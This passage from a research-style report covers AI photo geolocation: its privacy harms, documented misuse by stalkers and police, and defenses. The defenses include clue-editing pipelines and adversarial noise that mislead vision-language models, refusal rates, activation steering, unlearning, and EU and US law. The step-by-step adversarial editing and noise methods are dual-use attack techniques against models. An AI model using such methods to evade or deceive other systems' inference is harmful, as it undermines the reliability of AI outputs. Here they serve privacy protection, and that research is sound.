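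Li, Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, probably in part because they removed street scenes with too few clues. The results also depend on what counts as a social media photo, since a holiday picture in front of a cathedral is much easier to locate than a selfie in a kitchen.

Privacy International lists a dozen kinds of risk. Those to the people in the photos include identification, tracking, gendered threats, authoritarian surveillance and commercial exploitation. Others involve the data used to build the models, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular photo was in the training data. Privacy International also warns that people may speak or protest less freely if any picture of them could reveal where they were.

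The evidence for these harms is uneven:

| Harm | Documented | Forecast, or not publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking and gendered threats | GeoSpy users asked for help finding specific women | A stalker reaching a victim with such a tool |
| Police surveillance | Two agencies bought GeoSpy | Tracking people who are not suspects; discriminatory policing |
| Mistaken accusations | Locators often give wrong answers | An arrest based on a wrong location |
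| Commercial exploitation | Raven's results quote rental listings | Social media companies selling inferred locations |
| Unequal performance | Lower accuracy for some regions | Harm to particular people as a result |
| Less free speech and assembly | – | People avoiding posts or protests for fear of being located |

404 Media wrote in January 2025 that stalkers were in some cases already using this technology, which is a stronger claim than the table makes. The only evidence in its article is requests for help, many of which other users rejected. The article does not describe any victim found with GeoSpy.

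Such cases would be hard to discover because a victim may never learn how a stalker got an address, and a search in a general chatbot leaves no public record. The number of confirmed cases therefore probably understates the harm by an unknown amount.

Quintin's main concern about police use is scale. He told 404 Media that searching for the location of one photo in a serious criminal case is very different from processing photos in bulk to build a database of where people have been. The license Heinen offered the Los Angeles police allowed about one search a day, which would suit individual cases but not bulk processing. But a company could easily sell a larger allowance, and the terms of the two confirmed purchases are not public.

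## What can protect people from being located through their photos?

Removing GPS data from a photo doesn't stop a model from working out the location from what the photo shows. Editing the visible clues works much better in tests, but it makes the photo slightly less accurate and fails for some pictures. Models rarely refuse to locate a photo. European data protection law probably covers a location inferred from a photo, but the US Constitution probably allows police to infer a location from a single public photo without a warrant.

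### Removing metadata and covering clues

A phone can store a photo's coordinates in the image file. Deleting them stops people from reading the location from the file, and major platforms have begun to do this by default. Deleting them has no effect on a system that infers the location from what the photo shows.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photos and excluded metadata, famous landmarks and other direct signs of the place. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km, at about 17 cents per photo. More than half of the photos came from public Flickr collections, so some may have been in the model's training data.

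Covering one revealing detail does little if other clues remain. Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study, *GeoCloak*. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 28.6% of the original photos. That fell to 25.4% when a white patch covered the top-ranked clue, and to 24.0% when the clue was blurred. The blur may have been too weak to matter, because it would be almost invisible if the reported setting is in pixels. Covering every sign, license plate and storefront would presumably protect people better, but the photo would look censored.

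### Changing the clues

Another system has the same name. *GeoCloak* by Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) edits a photo repeatedly until a model can no longer name the right country:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the clues in the photo, scores how precisely each one identifies the place, and guesses the location.
2. The system picks a clue with a high score for its size. A sign that scores 0.9 and fills 1% of the photo comes before a temple that scores 1.0 and fills 30%.
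3. An image editor replaces or erases the clue, restyles part of the background, or adds a misleading object. If a clue is too large to edit, the system can add faint noise instead.
4. The system checks that the main objects are unchanged and that the new photo's CLIP embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the original's. If not, it undoes the edit and tries something else.
5. Gemini tries to locate the photo again. The process stops when it names the wrong country, or after 20 rounds.

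The user has to supply the true location so that the system can tell when a guess is wrong.

In one example, the system changed a Moroccan license plate to a French one, and Gemini's guess moved from Rabat to Casablanca. Attempts to change a shop sign altered the photo too much, so the system undid them. It then replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, and the guess moved to Oran in Algeria.

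Wu and colleagues tested the edited photos against 11 combinations of models and methods. On average, the share of photos placed in the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. The edits also worked against GeoCLIP, whose city accuracy on IM2GPS3k photos fell from 12.1% to 5.0%. These results leave out photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, on the assumption that their owners want people to know the place. Such photos made up between 21% and 55% of the photos, depending on the test set.

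Some photos could still be located after the edits. Among those that at least eight of the 11 attacking models could locate at first, an average of 2.75 models still succeeded. Someone who tries several models may still get the right city, but they would also get wrong answers and have no obvious way to tell which is right. Five of the models named the right city for 15.9% of the edited photos when the prompt warned of planted clues, compared with 11.1% without the warning.

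Two people compared 100 edited photos with the originals and rated their overall quality at 4.43 out of 5 on average. The average CLIP similarity was 0.92, but this is weaker evidence that the edits preserved the photos' meaning, because the system rejects edits that score below 0.85.

An edited photo can look natural and still show something false, like the French license plate in the Rabat photo. That may not matter for a holiday picture, but it would make the photo useless as news or evidence. Protecting a photo also takes a median of 8.3 minutes and costs a median of 32 cents. Unless users run open models themselves, they have to send the original photo and its true location to an AI company.

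Xu and colleagues edit only one clue per photo, which hides the city better than the country. GPT-5 named the right city for 9.5% of their edited photos, down from 32.2% before editing, but still named the right country for 83.4%. Shi and colleagues first choose a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then edit several small clues to fit it. Gemini 3 Flash placed 3.8% of their edited photos within 1 km of the true location, down from 25.7%. *GeoEdit* (2026) aims to mislead human investigators as well as models.

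### Adding faint noise

Noise-based methods change the pixels slightly without altering the objects in the photo. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They can't see inside commercial models, so they calculate the noise on three CLIP models and hope it also misleads the commercial ones.

To find out what to disrupt, they estimate the geographic part of a photo's embedding:

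geographic part ≈ f(photo) − g(description)

Here f is CLIP's image encoder and g is its text encoder. GPT-4o writes the description and leaves out anything that hints at the place. For example, if the photo's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the description's is (0.6, 0.2), the difference is (0, 0.6), so the noise should change the second number and preserve the first. The estimate is rough because the difference also contains everything else the description leaves out.

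The noise also works against models it was not made for, but better against some than others. It reduced the share of Street View images that Claude 3.5 placed within 750 km of their true location from 57.8% to 12.5%. GPT-4o's share fell from 73.4% to 17.5%, but Gemini 2.5's fell only from 79.2% to 59.1%.

Wu and colleagues later tested GeoShield and M-Attack, an older noise method, on newer models. The table shows how often each model named the right city when asked directly:

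| Model | Original photo | M-Attack | GeoShield | GeoCloak (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 46.9% | 25.2% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 21.5% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 31.1% | 15.3% | 11.8% | 6.5% |

GeoShield clearly helped against all four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still located a third of the photos. The test may understate GeoShield's effect a little, because it used 100 rounds of optimization and Liu and colleagues used 200. The noise was also quite visible. Raters gave GeoShield's photos 2.53 out of 5 for overall quality and M-Attack's 2.63.

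Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that noise calculated on CLIP often fails against commercial models because CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, while those models reason from spatial and contextual clues. They instead calculate noise on GeoCLIP and add it inside an image generator rather than directly to the pixels. This reduced accuracy within 1 km to less than 5% on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GeoCLIP uses CLIP's image encoder, so the improvement presumably comes from targeting coordinates, from using the image generator, or from both.

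Another method, presented in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had more modest results. It uses noise designed to disrupt the steps by which a model narrows down a location. At the level of a census tract, roughly a neighborhood, it achieved a protection rate of 33.8%, compared with 19.4% for the best earlier method.

Noise may also stop working over time, because a future model may have an image encoder that the noise in an already posted photo doesn't affect. By contrast, editing out a sign in Khmer script hides it from every later model and from human viewers too.

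### What makers forbid and what models refuse

In the model card it published with CLIP in 2021, OpenAI declared surveillance and facial recognition out of scope, however well the model performs. But it released CLIP under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, so the card is only advice.

The rules for newer models mostly concern the user's purpose. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids monitoring or profiling people without their authorization. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned tracking a person's physical location without consent, and Google's policy of December 2024 bans tracking or monitoring people without consent. As worded, none of these rules prohibits asking where a photo was taken. A company that sees only one photo and one question usually can't tell whether the user is tracking someone.

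Most models rarely refused to locate photos when Wu and colleagues tested them through their programming interfaces, using two methods of asking. With unedited photos, o3 refused 28.1% of requests under one method and none under the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus refused at most 0.2% under either. They left out Anthropic's Claude because many photos exceeded its size limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals are not a sufficient safeguard. Refusals also offer no protection against locators such as GeoCLIP, which never refuse requests.

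A model could instead give a less precise answer when a photo seems private. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,198 photos that people had labeled with the appropriate level of detail: a continent or similar area at most, a country or city, or the exact place. The answers of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, matched the label for 47.3% of the test photos. A linear probe on the model's activations from before it answered matched the label for 57.6%. So the model contained information about the appropriate level that its answers didn't reflect.

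The researchers used such a signal to choose a level of detail, then steered the model toward it by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations as it wrote. This raised the share of matching answers to 58.5% and reduced the share with too much detail from 43.6% to 30.7%. Across four models and three general tests, the loss was under 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 cases. The method limits what a model writes about a location, but the model can still work out the location.

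### Could a model lose the ability altogether?

A brief literature search found no experiment that removed CLIP's or a VLM's ability to locate photos and measured what else the model lost. Such an experiment could try switching off the model's location features or using unlearning, which retrains a model to forget something specific.

Unlearning may only hide knowledge. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that ordinary prompts can make unlearning look more complete than it is. *ICED* (2026) adds that one image often contains several entangled concepts, so removing one can damage the others.

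Knowledge of location is probably especially hard to remove from a model without harming its other abilities. A model that can identify the Eiffel Tower and the city it stands in can locate a photo of it. Similarly, Japanese writing suggests Japan, and a regional dish suggests its region. Erasing all these links would make a model worse at describing landmarks, reading signs and naming food. Removing attention heads from CLIP and swapping activations in Qwen2.5-VL both had side effects of this kind.

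A VLM might also infer a photo's region even if its image encoder could no longer distinguish between countries. For example, if the encoder could still read a phone number on a shop sign, the language model could infer the region from the number.

Any test of removing a model's ability to locate photos should measure how much worse the model does on landmarks, signs and food, then briefly retrain it on geotagged photos to see how easily the ability comes back. Even complete removal would not affect the copies of CLIP, StreetCLIP and GeoCLIP that people have already downloaded.

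### European law

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An address that a model infers from a named person's selfie is therefore almost certainly personal data, even though that person never provided it. The definition does not cover a location with no link to anyone, such as that of an empty beach.

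The GDPR still applies to photos that people post publicly. A company that works out where they were taken needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override. But the regulation exempts purely personal activities, which may include locating a photo out of curiosity, and a separate EU directive governs police investigations.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health and religion. Location is not on the list, although placing someone at a clinic or a mosque may reveal their health or religion. California's privacy law lists precise geolocation as sensitive, but defines it as data derived from a device, which may exclude a guess based on what a photo shows. Wang and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe location as sensitive personal information under both laws.

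The EU AI Act doesn't name photo geolocation among its banned practices or high-risk uses. Its rules on biometrics cover people's bodies and behavior, not their surroundings, and its ban on indiscriminate image scraping applies to facial recognition databases. A tool that police use to locate photos could still count as high-risk if its purpose is to assess the reliability of evidence or to profile people during an investigation, but it might not if it only suggests where to search. This uncertainty is consistent with the accountability gaps that Privacy International sees in the oversight of VLMs.

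### Should police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court said this protection does not cover what a person knowingly exposes to the public. Running one publicly posted photo through a locator is therefore probably not a search, so police would not need a warrant.

Courts might treat locating hundreds of one person's photos differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. Years of located photos could be similarly revealing. But a court could decide that police don't need a warrant to locate posted photos, because people choose which photos to post, while phones create location records automatically.

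*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) may offer little protection against the use of a product such as Raven to match a posted photo of a room to an address. In that case, police had pointed a thermal camera at a house. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they use technology that isn't in general public use to learn details of a home that they couldn't otherwise learn without entering it. With a posted photo, the owner has already shown the room, and the tool reveals only the address.

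The case for letting police locate photos under a warrant is strongest when the photo is the only lead, such as a photo of an abused child in an unknown room. A judge could check that the investigation justifies the search, and US law already lets police act without a warrant when someone is in immediate danger.

But a warrant doesn't make the tool accurate. If nobody has published an error rate for a room matcher, a judge can't know how reliable its answer is. That is a reason to require independent testing of the tool, and to require other evidence for the address before police enter. Bulk searches need the strictest limits, because most of the people whose photos are searched would not be suspects and no judge could review each photo.
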